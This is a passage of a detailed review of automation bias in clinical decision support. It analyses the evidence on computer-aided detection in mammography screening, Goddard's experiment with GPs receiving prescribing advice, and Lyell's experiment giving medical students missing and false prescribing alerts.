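A hospital needs to know what will happen with the readers it has, even if a manufacturer could answer that those who drop a finding because it has no prompt are ignoring the label's warning. The trial's readers had already been told to examine the films normally before looking at the prompts. Alberdi and colleagues add that a warning can help only readers who are aware of using prompts in this way. A warning also would not help a reader who passes a doubtful film on the first look because they expect prompts to follow, since that reader never drops a finding.

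## Detection software in routine breast screening

American radiologists took up CAD quickly once insurers paid for it. Congress extended Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, to cover CAD in 2001, three years after the FDA approved the ImageChecker, and Medicare raised its payment in 2002. Radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. By 2008 they used it on 74% of those in the Medicare population, according to a review by Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019), *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*.

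Masud and colleagues say that CAD use with digital screening mammograms rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012. The original figures come from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a group of registries that link mammograms to later cancer diagnoses. They are the share of all screening mammograms that were both digital and read with CAD, so part of the rise came from the switch from film to digital machines. Radiologists in the consortium already used CAD on about 79% of digital mammograms between 2003 and 2009.

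Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD and many private insurers paid over $20, for a total of more than $400 million a year. Insurers did not pay for a second radiologist to read the images. In a survey of 257 American radiologists that Masud and colleagues describe, 74% thought a second reader improved cancer detection and only 55% thought CAD did. Yet more than three-quarters used CAD on at least some screening mammograms, and 72% did not use a second reader. Payment probably explains some of this difference in use.

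### Whether radiologists read first

Nover and colleagues describe rules under which radiologists read the mammogram before they see the CAD prompts and keep any findings of their own that CAD did not mark. If radiologists follow these rules, CAD can add recalls but not prevent them.

Researchers know little about whether radiologists kept to this order outside trials. Masud and colleagues searched the literature from 2010 to 2018 and found that studies did not describe how practices had implemented CAD. The large American evaluations recorded only whether a radiologist or facility used the software.

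Reading times offer some indirect evidence of whether readers search less when they have prompts. Looking at prompts after a complete reading has to add time, and in one small study that Masud and colleagues describe, it added 23 seconds (19%) to the average reading and changed the radiologist's conclusion in five of 267 cases. But in Jung, Kang and colleagues (2014), *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, 20 Korean readers took an average of 127 minutes to read 100 mammograms without CAD and 104 minutes with it, so they probably searched less when they had prompts. Their accuracy did not change significantly. This evidence is weak because 13 of the 20 were still in training, and because each session mixed mammograms with and without prompts, so it is unclear how the researchers timed the two conditions separately.

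### Counting what the software adds

Freer and Ulissey's 2001 study of 12,860 women at a community breast centre in Plano, Texas, did the most for CAD's early reputation. The radiologist read each mammogram without the software and recorded a decision, then immediately looked at the software's prompts and recorded another.

The radiologist found 41 cancers alone and eight more after seeing the prompts, an increase of 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, so about 150 more women were recalled, or 19 for each extra cancer. The proportion of biopsies that found cancer stayed at 38%. When Freer presented the results, he said that no other technology had raised his centre's detection rate by 20% at one time, according to CancerNetwork. Other groups adopted the same design, and Morton, Whaley and colleagues applied it to 21,349 mammograms in *Screening mammograms*. Jung and colleagues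 cite gains in detection of 4.7% to 19.5% from such studies.

These gains depend on the first reading being as good as it would have been without CAD. The radiologist in Plano knew that the prompts were coming. Suppose that the same radiologist, in a clinic that had never bought the software, would have found 45 of those cancers instead of 41. The study would still show eight extra cancers, but the true gain would be four. If the radiologist would have found 49, the software would have added nothing. In general:

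true gain = cancers added after the prompts − cancers lost from the first reading − cancers dropped after the prompts

A study in which radiologists read each mammogram first without the software's prompts and then with them can measure how many more cancers they find with the prompts. If it records the decisions from both readings, it can also count cancers they flagged at first but dismissed after seeing the prompts. It can't measure how many cancers they miss on the first reading because they expect prompts, since it includes no readings by radiologists who weren't expecting them.

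It also leaves out cancers that both the radiologist and the software missed, unless the researchers follow the women for long enough to find them. The radiologist's 41 out of 49 is therefore a share of the cancers found, not a sensitivity. The software marked 40 of the 49, so the other nine were found only because the radiologist saw them without a prompt. Cancers like these would be the most likely to go undetected if the first reading were less careful, and any that were missed would not appear in the results.

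The error could also go the other way, because a radiologist who must record an unaided answer may read more carefully than usual, leaving less for the software to add.

### Comparing screening with and without CAD

Joshua Fenton, a family doctor at the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues compared whole facilities and followed the women for a year to find cancers that radiologists had missed. Their first study, published in 2007, covered 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado from 1998 to 2002. Seven of them adopted CAD during that time, and all seven used the ImageChecker.

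After adopting CAD, those seven facilities recalled about 31 more women per 1,000 and did about three more biopsies per 1,000, but found almost exactly as many cancers as before. Fenton's group estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 points, but only 156 women with cancer had been screened with CAD, so the increase could easily be due to chance. The researchers calculated that a reliable answer would require about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with the software. In an editorial, the radiologist Ferris Hall called the results surprising and disappointing, MDedge reported.

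The second, much larger study, *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (Fenton, Abraham and colleagues, 2011), analysed 1.6 million film mammograms from 90 facilities between 1998 and 2006. Twenty-five facilities had used CAD, for an average of 27.5 months, and NEJM Clinician reported that their recall rate rose by only half a percentage point. The two studies are not independent, because they used data from the same consortium and their years overlap.

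Constance Lehman and colleagues published the third comparison in 2015. They used 625,625 mammograms, all digital, taken at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009, and knew for each one whether the radiologist had used CAD.

| Measure (without CAD → with CAD) | Fenton's 2007 study | Fenton's 2011 study | Lehman's 2015 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer screened with CAD | 156 | 1,013 | 2,520 |
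| Recall rate | 10.1% → 13.2% | 8.4% → 8.9% | 9.1% → 8.7% |
| Specificity | 90.2% → 87.2% | 91.9% → 91.4% | 91.4% → 91.6% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% → 84.0% (not significant) | no change | 87.3% → 85.3% (not significant) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 → 4.20 | not given here | 4.10 → 4.06 |

The table compares facilities before and after they adopted CAD for Fenton's two studies, and mammograms that radiologists read with and without it for Lehman's. None of the studies found a significant gain in sensitivity. After Lehman's results, Fenton (2015), in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, asked Congress to stop paying for it. A telephone survey cited by Masud and colleagues found that 92.3% of American digital mammography practices still used CAD in 2016.

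### One reader with CAD against two readers

European guidelines call for two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, as Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) explain in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. CADET II, a trial by Fiona Gilbert and colleagues in the British screening programme, tested whether CAD could replace one of the two radiologists. The trial, published as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), included 31,057 women and used matched pairs to compare the cancers found by one reader with CAD and by two readers without it.

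One reader with CAD found about as many cancers as two readers, but recalled slightly more women. A later cost analysis, which Masud and colleagues summarise, found that replacing the second reader with CAD would cost the health service between £227 and £590 more per 1,000 women, depending on the size of the screening unit, because equipment, training and further assessment cost more than the reading time saved.

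CADET II is the best evidence from routine screening that CAD helped. Jung and colleagues cite estimates that a second reader increases the number of cancers found by 4% to 15%, so a single reader using CAD who matches a pair has presumably gained about that much from the software, even after any loss from a less careful first reading. But the trial had no group of single readers without CAD, so this gain is inferred. Readers in a trial may also follow the prescribed reading order more strictly than radiologists do in ordinary practice.

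### What the missing benefit says about automation bias

The American studies are compatible with radiologists having relied too much on CAD, and are sometimes taken as evidence of it, but CAD might have failed to help for several other reasons.

Inexperience with the software is the easiest explanation to rule out. The results barely changed when Fenton's group, in the 2007 study, left out the first three months after each facility adopted CAD, or when Lehman's group left out each radiologist's first year with it.

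Differences between the women explain a little more. Cancers are harder to see in women who had a mammogram recently, because the earlier one has usually caught the obvious cancers. In Lehman's study, 73% of mammograms read with CAD came from women screened a year earlier, against 57.5% of those read without it. If radiologists had been as sensitive with CAD as without it in each group of women, their overall sensitivity with CAD would have been about 86.6%. The different mix of women therefore accounts for about a third of the two-point difference in the raw counts. After Lehman's group adjusted for this mix and for calendar year, the difference was not significant.

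False prompts are a more substantial explanation, because few women at screening have cancer and CAD puts up to four marks on the average mammogram. Using the most optimistic estimate, that CAD finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women, Lehman's group calculated that a radiologist would have to reject 2,000 to 4,000 false prompts to find it. Radiologists who took false prompts seriously would recall more healthy women, and in the 2007 study they evidently did. In the digital study the recall rate was no higher with CAD, so false recalls can't explain the missing benefit there. Radiologists had apparently learned to dismiss nearly all the prompts.

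Radiologists could then dismiss correct prompts too. In an Italian reading test by Ciatto and colleagues, the software marked ten of the 11 cancers that were clearly visible on the old films. With 19 radiologists, that makes 190 readings of a visible, correctly prompted cancer. The radiologists recalled at most 131 of these, so they passed over at least 59 (31%). This is less careless than it sounds, because the software also marked 73 of the 89 healthy women, so a prompt was very weak evidence of cancer.

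Radiologists who dismiss correct prompts can lose all of CAD's benefit, but this alone cannot lower their sensitivity below what it would be without CAD. Sensitivity falls below that level only if their own reading suffers because they search less carefully, take a missing prompt as reassurance, or are distracted by the prompts. A loss of sensitivity is therefore a better sign of automation bias in these studies than the absence of a gain.

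Lehman's group found one such loss among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without, and their odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.97). Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill but not differences between the mammograms. These radiologists worked at some sites that had CAD and others that did not, and they may have used it more often on difficult images. The listed adjustments for this analysis also leave out calendar year and breast density. The radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's average rate, so the difference in sensitivity amounts to about 15 cancers. Lehman and colleagues rightly advise caution about the result.

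The kinds of cancer found may be another sign of automation bias. CAD is better at marking calcifications than masses, and calcifications are a common sign of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. With CAD, detection of DCIS rose from 0.95 to 1.19 per 1,000 in Lehman's study and from 1.17 to 1.57 in Fenton's first, while detection of invasive cancer fell from 3.05 to 2.91 and from 2.98 to 2.63. One would expect this pattern if radiologists found more of what the software marks well and overlooked more of what it marks badly, as readers did in the laboratory. But only the rise in Lehman's study was statistically significant, and both falls in invasive cancer could be due to chance. Finding more DCIS is also of doubtful benefit, since some of these women would never have become ill.

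Both groups measured overall accuracy by the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against false alarms, which is meant not to depend on how readily a radiologist recalls women. The area was significantly lower with CAD in both studies. It was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without in the 2007 study, and 0.84 and 0.88 in Lehman's, which used only part of the curve. These differences make it less likely that CAD merely led radiologists to recall more or fewer women. However, false prompts that make healthy tissue look suspicious would lower the area just as missed cancers would.

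A loss as large as the 4.7 points on unprompted features in the British laboratory trial would probably not have shown up in any of these studies. If it applied to a quarter of cancers in routine screening, overall sensitivity would fall by about 1.2 points. In Lehman's study, the 95% interval for sensitivity without CAD was 5.2 points wide, from 84.5% to 89.7%.

More mammograms would narrow that interval but would not show why sensitivity had changed. The registries recorded that a radiologist had used CAD, but not where it had put its prompts or what the radiologist had thought before seeing them. If facilities had kept the prompts, researchers could have counted how many of the missed cancers the software had marked. A surplus of marked cancers among those missed would suggest that radiologists had dismissed prompts. If they missed more unmarked cancers than radiologists do without CAD,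 that would suggest automation bias.

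## General practitioners who changed a right prescription to a wrong one

For her doctoral thesis at City University London, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, Goddard (2012) ran an experiment designed to measure automation bias. Her systematic review with colleagues had found that little of the earlier evidence came from such experiments. British general practitioners (GPs) wrote a prescription, saw a computer's suggestion and could then change their prescription. The experiment therefore recorded what clinicians thought before they saw the computer's output, which the American mammography registries had not done. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt published the results in a journal paper in 2014.

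### Twenty patients on a web page

Goddard wrote 35 short cases based on anonymised real ones, asked GPs and a pharmacist to check them, and kept the 20 they agreed on most. Ten were of medium difficulty and ten hard. Each case came with a diagnosis that the participating GPs could assume was correct, so they only had to choose the treatment. They worked online, in one sitting of up to half an hour.

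For each case, the GP typed a prescription and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 6. The simulator then suggested a drug, dose and frequency. The GP could keep or replace the original prescription, and rated their confidence again. For each GP, the program randomly chose three medium cases and three hard ones to receive wrong advice, so 14 of the 20 suggestions (70%) were right. Goddard had found no healthcare study that stated how often its system was right, so she took the figure from aviation research, in which people grew more watchful and performed better once a system's reliability fell below about 70%.

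The wrong advice was plausible, and often only one detail of the case ruled it out. For a man with renal colic, the simulator could suggest an injection of diclofenac, a common choice for the pain, but he was already taking naproxen, a drug of the same class. For a man with nosebleeds, it could recommend a nasal cream that his peanut allergy ruled out. For an infected elbow, the wrong advice was a painkiller without an antibiotic. The information sheet warned the GPs that some advice might be incorrect, but did not tell them that the study was about automation bias.

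### 68 changes for the better and 27 for the worse

Twenty-six GPs completed all 20 cases, which gave 520 prescriptions before advice and 520 after it.

| | Right after advice | Wrong after advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before advice | 235 | 27 | 262 |
| Wrong before advice | 68 | 190 | 258 |
| Total | 303 | 217 | 520 |

The share of right prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, a statistically significant increase. GPs changed a wrong prescription to a right one in 68 cases (13.1% of all cases) and a right one to a wrong one in 27 (5.2%), a net gain of 41 right prescriptions. Fifteen of the 26 GPs made at least one change from right to wrong. The net benefit would disappear if each of these changes did about two and a half times as much harm as a change from wrong to right did good.

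The 5.2% understates the effect of wrong advice, because 70% of the cases came with correct advice. Goddard also divides the 27 switches by the 156 cases with wrong advice, which gives 17.3%. But only GPs who were right at first could switch to a wrong answer. The simulator assigned wrong advice at random, so GPs should have been right at first in about 79 of those 156 cases. If all 27 switches followed wrong advice, the GPs gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the simulator contradicted it.

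By the same arithmetic, GPs would have been wrong at first in about 181 of the 364 cases with correct advice. They switched to the right answer in 68 of them, or 38%. So when advice contradicted their first answer, they followed it only slightly more often if it was correct than if it was wrong. Goddard reached a similar conclusion by another method. Of the 95 switches between right and wrong answers, 28% went from right to wrong, about what one would expect if GPs could not tell good advice from bad, since 30% of the advice was bad.

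By the same estimate, the GPs also kept a wrong prescription despite correct advice about 113 times, four times as often as they changed a right one to a wrong one. If they had always followed the simulator, they would have been right 70% of the time instead of 58%. The junior doctors in Goodacre's ECG study also rejected correct advice, although their program was much more accurate.

GPs' accuracy rose by 18.7 percentage points when the simulator's advice was correct and fell by 17.3 points when it was wrong. By the break-even formula, a system would have to be right about 48% of the time to do more good than harm, compared with about 36% for the Pittsburgh residents. If GPs accepted wrong advice no more often than they did here, a system that was right 95% of the time would lead them to change a right prescription to a wrong one in fewer than 1% of cases.

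### How Goddard scored the prescriptions

These counts depend on judgements about which prescriptions were right. The GPs typed their answers as free text, and Goddard marked them against British reference works such as the British National Formulary. Three clinicians re-marked 20 randomly chosen answers and reached 85% agreement. Goddard acknowledges that prescribing seldom has a true gold standard, and says the direction of a change mattered more to her than the absolute mark.

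That priority affected the marking when a GP named the right drug but gave no dose. If the GP then adopted the correct dose from the advice, Goddard marked the first answer wrong, so that the change counted as an improvement. If the GP adopted a wrong dose, she marked the first answer right, so that the change counted as a switch to wrong. Both choices are defensible, since the GP could have looked up the dose. But the mark for the same first answer depended on what the GP did next, and this rule can only increase the number of switches in each direction. Goddard does not say how many of the 27 and 68 switches arose this way.

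### Trust, confidence, experience and difficulty

Goddard tested whether certain doctors or cases were more prone to switching. The results look different for all 117 changes than for the 27 from a right prescription to a wrong one.

| Factor | Effect on changing any prescription | Effect on switching to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in decision support in general | No difference | No difference |
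| More trust in this simulator | More changes (significant) | More, but not significant (p = 0.07) |
| Less confidence in the first answer | More changes (significant) | Not reported |
| Fewer years of clinical experience | More changes (significant) | More, but not significant (p = 0.07) |
| Harder case | More changes, but not significant (p = 0.06) | No difference |
| More frequent use of decision support | No difference | No difference |

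None of these factors significantly predicted a switch from a right prescription to a wrong one. With only 27 such switches, the experiment could have missed all but the strongest effects. The results closest to significance are also weaker than they look, because their p-values match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. The more usual two-sided tests would give p-values between about 0.12 and 0.14.

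Goddard's abstract lists task difficulty, trust in the simulator and confidence as influences on switching, but her data support only trust and confidence, and only as predictors of whether GPs changed their minds. The cases did differ in difficulty, since the GPs were less accurate and less confident on the hard ones. Twelve years later, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* that previous research highlights trust, self-confidence and task difficulty as key determinants of automation bias.

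The direction of the link with trust is uncertain. Goddard asked about trust in decision support before the cases and about trust in the simulator after them, so a GP who had just accepted several suggestions might have reported trusting the simulator for that reason. She later thought she should have asked about trust in each piece of advice. Four GPs described the advice as unreliable, yet each changed between two and four prescriptions, and two of them changed a right prescription to a wrong one.

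GPs' average confidence in their first answer was 3.76 out of 6 when they went on to change it and 4.5 when they did not. But when Goddard grouped the GPs by both trust and average confidence, only trust had a significant effect on the number of changes. Taking more advice when unsure is sensible, but it helps only if the advice is good. GPs were as confident after switching to a wrong prescription as after switching to a right one, so they would have had no particular reason to look up the wrong one.

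The GPs had between two and 40 years of clinical experience. Those who had practised longer changed fewer prescriptions (a correlation of −0.61), but experience was not significantly related to accuracy before or after the advice. The more experienced GPs were evidently more settled in their answers, and would therefore have rejected good suggestions along with bad ones.

More recent evidence is more favourable to senior doctors. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), primary-care physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections with advice from an AI that did not exist. On the index of automation bias, where a value above 1 means the advice misled people, students scored 1.4 and doctors with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9. The index for keeping a wrong answer despite good advice also fell with experience, from 1.1 to 0.68.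 These senior doctors seem to have told good advice from bad, whereas those in Goddard's study mostly kept their original answers.

### What answering first changes

The design's main strength is that it records each GP's first answer, which separates commission errors from errors the GP had already made alone. It can't show omission errors, because the simulator made a suggestion in every case. It also doesn't count any harm in the roughly 77 cases that must have combined a wrong first answer with wrong advice.

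Some GPs might also have changed their answer without any advice. Goddard had no control condition in which GPs reconsidered unaided, and she concedes that some switches may reflect uncertainty more than the computer's influence. But the changes tended to follow the direction of the advice, so chance second thoughts can't be the whole explanation. One person who piloted the study had switched from fluoxetine to the wrong antidepressant and described "a very real sense of falling for the automation bias".

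In ordinary practice, a GP seldom writes a complete prescription before the computer suggests one. Prescribing alerts do appear after an order, but they usually warn about a drug without suggesting a complete treatment. Committing to an answer first should make GPs less likely to switch, as with doctors who have already read an ECG themselves, and this may be why the GPs refused some of the good advice.

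Another feature of the experiment probably had the opposite effect. Once the advice appeared, GPs could not return to the case. Goddard did this so that improvements from rereading the case would not be mistaken for an effect of the advice. But it meant that GPs had to check the advice against the patient's details from memory. A GP who saw diclofenac suggested for renal colic had to remember that the patient was on naproxen, whereas a GP in a surgery would have the record open. The definition of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues use requires contrary evidence to be within reach, so some of the 27 switches might not meet it.

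The GPs also knew that a suggestion would follow every answer, so, like mammogram readers who expect prompts, they may have put less effort into their first answers. This could partly explain why only 50.4% of first answers were right.

The design also cannot show how an aid affects the information a doctor collects, because every GP read the same fixed text. That effect can be large. In the simulated consultations of *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (2017), GPs entered an average of 12.35 coded items about the patient with the system and 1.64 without it.

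### Twenty-six volunteers

Goddard planned to recruit at least 72 GPs and put half of them under time pressure, with about 30 seconds per decision. Her first appeal, through professional contacts, produced one participant. She dropped the time-pressure condition and paid a company to email 3,005 GPs, offering a prize draw for an iPod and a £100 charity donation. Only 119 opened the email, and 23 clicked through to the study. Further contacts brought registrations to 34, and 26 of those GPs finished.

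The volunteers were somewhat younger than British GPs as a whole, with a roughly similar mix of men and women. Goddard notes that her sample may exaggerate the rate of switching, because less experienced GPs changed more prescriptions. The volunteers may also have been unusually interested in healthcare technology, which could exaggerate the rate too. The study did not test the effect of time pressure, which she expected to increase reliance on the computer.

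The small numbers also make the main figure imprecise. If the 156 cases with wrong advice were independent, the 95% interval around the 17.3% would run from about 11% to 23%. They were not independent, because each GP supplied six of them and some GPs were much more willing to switch than others, so the true interval is wider.

A larger and more representative sample than Goddard's was possible, at least in the 1990s. *Evaluation of computer support for prescribing (CAPSULE) using simulated cases* (1997) invited a random sample of 50 GPs from one part of Oxfordshire, and 42 agreed to prescribe for 36 simulated cases each. With as many doctors and cases, and wrong advice in 30% of the cases, Goddard would have had about 450 chances to observe a switch to a wrong prescription. At the rate she found, she would have seen nearly 80 switches instead of 27.

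## Medical students facing missing and false prescribing alerts

For their 2017 experiment, Lyell and colleagues built a simulated prescribing system that could give a false alert or fail to give a needed one, and they kept a standard drug reference one click away throughout. This design avoided two problems with Goddard's experiment, which could not show omission errors and did not let its GPs go back to the case to check the advice.

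The 120 participants were in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities, so they would soon be prescribing on hospital wards. Their average age was 24. Just over half rated their knowledge of medicines as fair, and only seven had any training in using a prescribing system.

### How one scenario could produce two errors

Each student worked through nine scenarios, each with a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, like the list a junior doctor enters when a patient arrives on the ward. Only one medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. A clinical pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one scenario, serious in five and significant in three. The students had to prescribe everything except the medicines they judged unsafe.

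In three of each student's nine scenarios, the CDS was correct and showed an alert only when the student ordered the dangerous medicine. In another three it was incorrect, showing no alert for the dangerous medicine but one for a safe medicine. The remaining three were controls, in which the researchers told students that no software was checking their orders and advised them to use the drug reference.

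Suppose a patient is allergic to penicillin and the list contains amoxicillin (a penicillin), a blood-pressure tablet and paracetamol. Incorrect CDS shows no alert when the student orders the amoxicillin, but shows one for the blood-pressure tablet. Prescribing the amoxicillin is an omission error and leaving out the blood-pressure tablet is a commission error, and the same student can make both.

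Lyell and colleagues also varied how much work a scenario took. Six of the nine were simple, with three medicines and three other facts about the patient, such as an allergy or a test result. The other three were complex, with eight medicines and nine other facts. In three of the simple scenarios, a dose calculation interrupted students while they viewed drug information, and they had to finish it before going on. Each student met every combination of CDS quality and scenario type once, and the researchers randomised which patient appeared in which combination.

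The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been wrong, so "you should always double check with the inbuilt drug information reference". If the two disagreed, students were to follow the reference, which they could open from the medication chart, the order screen or the alert itself.

### Missed dangers and withheld medicines

| Error | No CDS (control) | Correct CDS | Incorrect CDS |
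|---|---|---|---|
| **Prescribed the dangerous medicine** | | | |
| Simple scenario | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Simple, with interruption | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% |
| Complex scenario | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| All scenarios | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| **Withheld the safe medicine** | | | |
| Simple scenario | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with interruption | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex scenario | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |
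| All scenarios | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students prescribed about half of the dangerous medicines when they worked without CDS, and only 8.3% when an alert warned them. But when the alert was missing, they prescribed 77.8%, which was 28.7 percentage points more than without CDS. False alerts led them to withhold 64.3% of the safe medicines, a rise of 56.9 points. Both increases were statistically significant in all three types of scenario.

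False alerts explain more of the errors in withholding safe medicines than missing alerts explain of the errors in overlooking dangers. Students would probably have overlooked about 63% of the dangers they missed even with no computer involved (49.1 of the 77.8), which is close to the share for unmarked cancers in the British mammography follow-up. They rarely withheld a safe medicine without an alert, so false alerts account for nearly nine in ten of those errors.

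By the break-even calculation from the ECG trials, the software would have to be right in about 41% of scenarios to help if only dangerous prescriptions count as errors, because correct CDS prevents 40.8 of these errors per 100 scenarios and incorrect CDS adds 28.7. The threshold rises to about 67% if withholding a safe medicine counts as much as prescribing a dangerous one. The CDS in this experiment was right in half of the scenarios where it was on, and by the second count the students did worse with it than without it. Equal weights probably make the software look worse than it is, since a doctor who leaves out a safe painkiller can add it the next day.

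Lyell and colleagues also report that incorrect CDS increased prescribing errors of all kinds by 86.6%, from 320 to 597. These totals include slips unrelated to the alerts, such as copying errors. They also appear to come from different numbers of scenarios, 324 without CDS and 356 with incorrect CDS, because the researchers dropped scenarios where the planned interruption didn't happen. Per scenario, the increase is about 70%.

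Neither interruptions nor complexity made automation bias detectably worse. With incorrect CDS, interrupted students missed 0.1 percentage points more dangers than uninterrupted ones and withheld 9.7 points fewer safe medicines (p = 0.08). Students with complex scenarios missed 4.2 points fewer dangers than those with simple ones. The study was a limited test of both, however. The interruption began only when a student was viewing drug information, and the half-finished order stayed on the screen, which made it easy to resume. The complex scenarios took about twice as long, but unaided students missed about as many dangers in them as in the simple ones, so the extra material may not have made the dangerous medicine harder to spot. The researchers also chose the sample size to detect a 25-point difference between incorrect CDS and no CDS, and an effect of complexity could easily be smaller.

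Students relied on the alerts despite the instruction to double-check. In *What happens when the robot makes a mistake*, a comment on the experiment, Walsh (2019) remarks that clinicians might complain of mixed messages, since they are told that CDS will help them a great deal but that they cannot rely on it completely. Walsh was clinical director of BMJ Best Practice, a CDS product. The students' instructions were mixed in the same way, because checking every order in the reference leaves little use for the alerts, and hearing that the alerts are highly accurate gives students a reason to check less.

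### Effort and checking

In 2018, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera published a second analysis of the experiment, *The effect of cognitive load and task complexity on automation bias in electronic prescribing*. Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task demands. According to the summary in Lyell and colleagues' 2019 paper, students who missed a danger experienced significantly lower load than those who caught it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if students relied on the software because they were overloaded. Load did not differ between students who made commission errors and those who did not.

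This fits the idea that people use alerts to save effort. But the lower load could also be a result of the error instead of its cause, because students who miss a dangerous medicine don't have to read about it or decide what to do.

The 2019 paper has more direct evidence of checking, since the prescribing system logged every visit to the drug reference. Lyell and colleagues left out the scenarios with interruptions, which had interfered with checking. In the rest, students opened at least one reference page in 64.7% of scenarios. Thirty-four students did so every time and 11 never did.

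| Medicine | Students who opened its reference page | Errors among those who opened it | Errors among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, no CDS | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Dangerous, correct alert | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Dangerous, alert missing | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Safe, false alert | 48.9% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

(The error rates in the last two rows match by coincidence. They come from different counts, such as 17 of 37 students and 51 of 111.)

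The first column shows that CDS changed where the students looked. They opened the page for the dangerous medicine in nearly half of the scenarios without CDS, and about as often when a correct alert pointed to it. When the alert was missing, only 15.4% did. Almost half opened the page for a safe medicine after a false alert. With CDS, the students were evidently willing to check an alert but seldom checked a medicine that had not triggered one.

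They also spent less time on the reference when they had CDS. In scenarios where they opened it, they spent an average of 34% of their time reading it without CDS, 26.6% with incorrect CDS and 18.2% with correct CDS. (The researchers had usable times for 366 of these 466 scenarios.) Saving this time is harmless when the alert is right, and it is much of the reason for having alerts. Every student worked with and without CDS, and the researchers randomised whether the control scenarios came first or last, so the software probably caused the reduced checking.

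It is less certain that reduced checking caused the errors. Lyell and colleagues think this very likely, and it is plausible, but the students chose when to open the reference. Someone who already suspects a medicine is more likely both to look it up and to leave it out. The differences in reading time were also small. Students who missed a danger spent 24.7% of their time on the reference, and those who caught it spent 28.4%, a gap of about six seconds in a simple scenario of typical length. For commission errors, the gap was about ten seconds.

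In these scenarios, students missed 47.1% of dangers without CDS and 77.1% when the alert was missing, a difference of 30 points. Based on the table, the rarer look-ups explain roughly 7 of those points. If students had opened the right page in only 15.4% of scenarios but had otherwise performed as they did without CDS, they would have missed about 54% of dangers. Using the error rates from the missing-alert scenarios instead gives an estimate of about 12 points.

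Most of the remainder comes from students who never opened the page. Among them, those without CDS missed 57.5% of dangers, and those with CDS missed 82.8% when the alert was missing. Perhaps the students with CDS thought less about each order, which would agree with the cognitive-load result. But the two groups may also have differed in knowledge. Without CDS, students who were unsure about a medicine had a reason to look it up, so those who didn't were more likely to know it already. With CDS, unsure students may have skipped the look-up. In that case, skipped look-ups caused more of the missed dangers than the estimate suggests.

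Students spent 33.6% of their time on the reference in simple scenarios and 19.5% in complex ones, but complexity had no clear effect on errors. Simple scenarios typically took 2 minutes 45 seconds and complex ones 5 minutes 25 seconds, so students spent about 55 seconds checking three medicines and only slightly longer, about 63 seconds, checking eight. Lyell and colleagues call it puzzling that less checking did not lead to more errors here. Students may have gone straight to the page they needed, since they opened the reference for the dangerous medicine about as often in complex scenarios as in simple ones.

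### Looking but not seeing

Of the students who opened the page for a medicine with a false alert, 46% still made the error of withholding it, even though the researchers had checked that each page gave clear and sufficient information. Lyell and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing" and compare it with similar lapses in earlier human-factors experiments.

The evidence of such an effect is weak for omission errors. Among students who opened the page for the dangerous medicine, 35% still prescribed it when they had no CDS, compared with 46% when the alert was missing. The second group had only 37 students, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Because about a third overlooked the danger on the page even without CDS, many of these errors look like ordinary difficulty using a drug reference.

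The case is stronger for commission errors. Without an alert, students in these scenarios withheld the same safe medicines only about 8% of the time, so the alert must account for much of the 46% rate among students who had the contradicting page open. These students may not all have been inattentive, because a false alert has higher verification complexity than a true one. A student can confirm that a medicine is dangerous by finding one line that matches the patient, but has to read the whole page to be satisfied that no such line exists. Some students may also have read the page properly and left the medicine out to be safe, although the researchers had told them to go by the reference.

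The logs also show whether students who made errors had never consulted the contrary evidence or had consulted it but followed the computer anyway, a distinction that Jovchevski and colleagues draw. Students had not opened the relevant page in 168 (91%) of the 185 omission errors with a missing alert and in 96 (65%) of the 147 commission errors after a false alert. Requiring prescribers to open the reference would therefore address most of the omission errors but leave a good part of the commission errors. Its effect on omission errors would probably be limited too. If every student had opened the page and done as well as those who opened it voluntarily, they would still have missed 46% of the dangers, about as many as with no CDS.

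### Ignoring alerts and relying on their absence

Hospital doctors seem to override alerts far more often than these students, who overrode 36% of false alerts and 8% of correct ones. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, report that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* gives an override rate of 98.9% for 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023.

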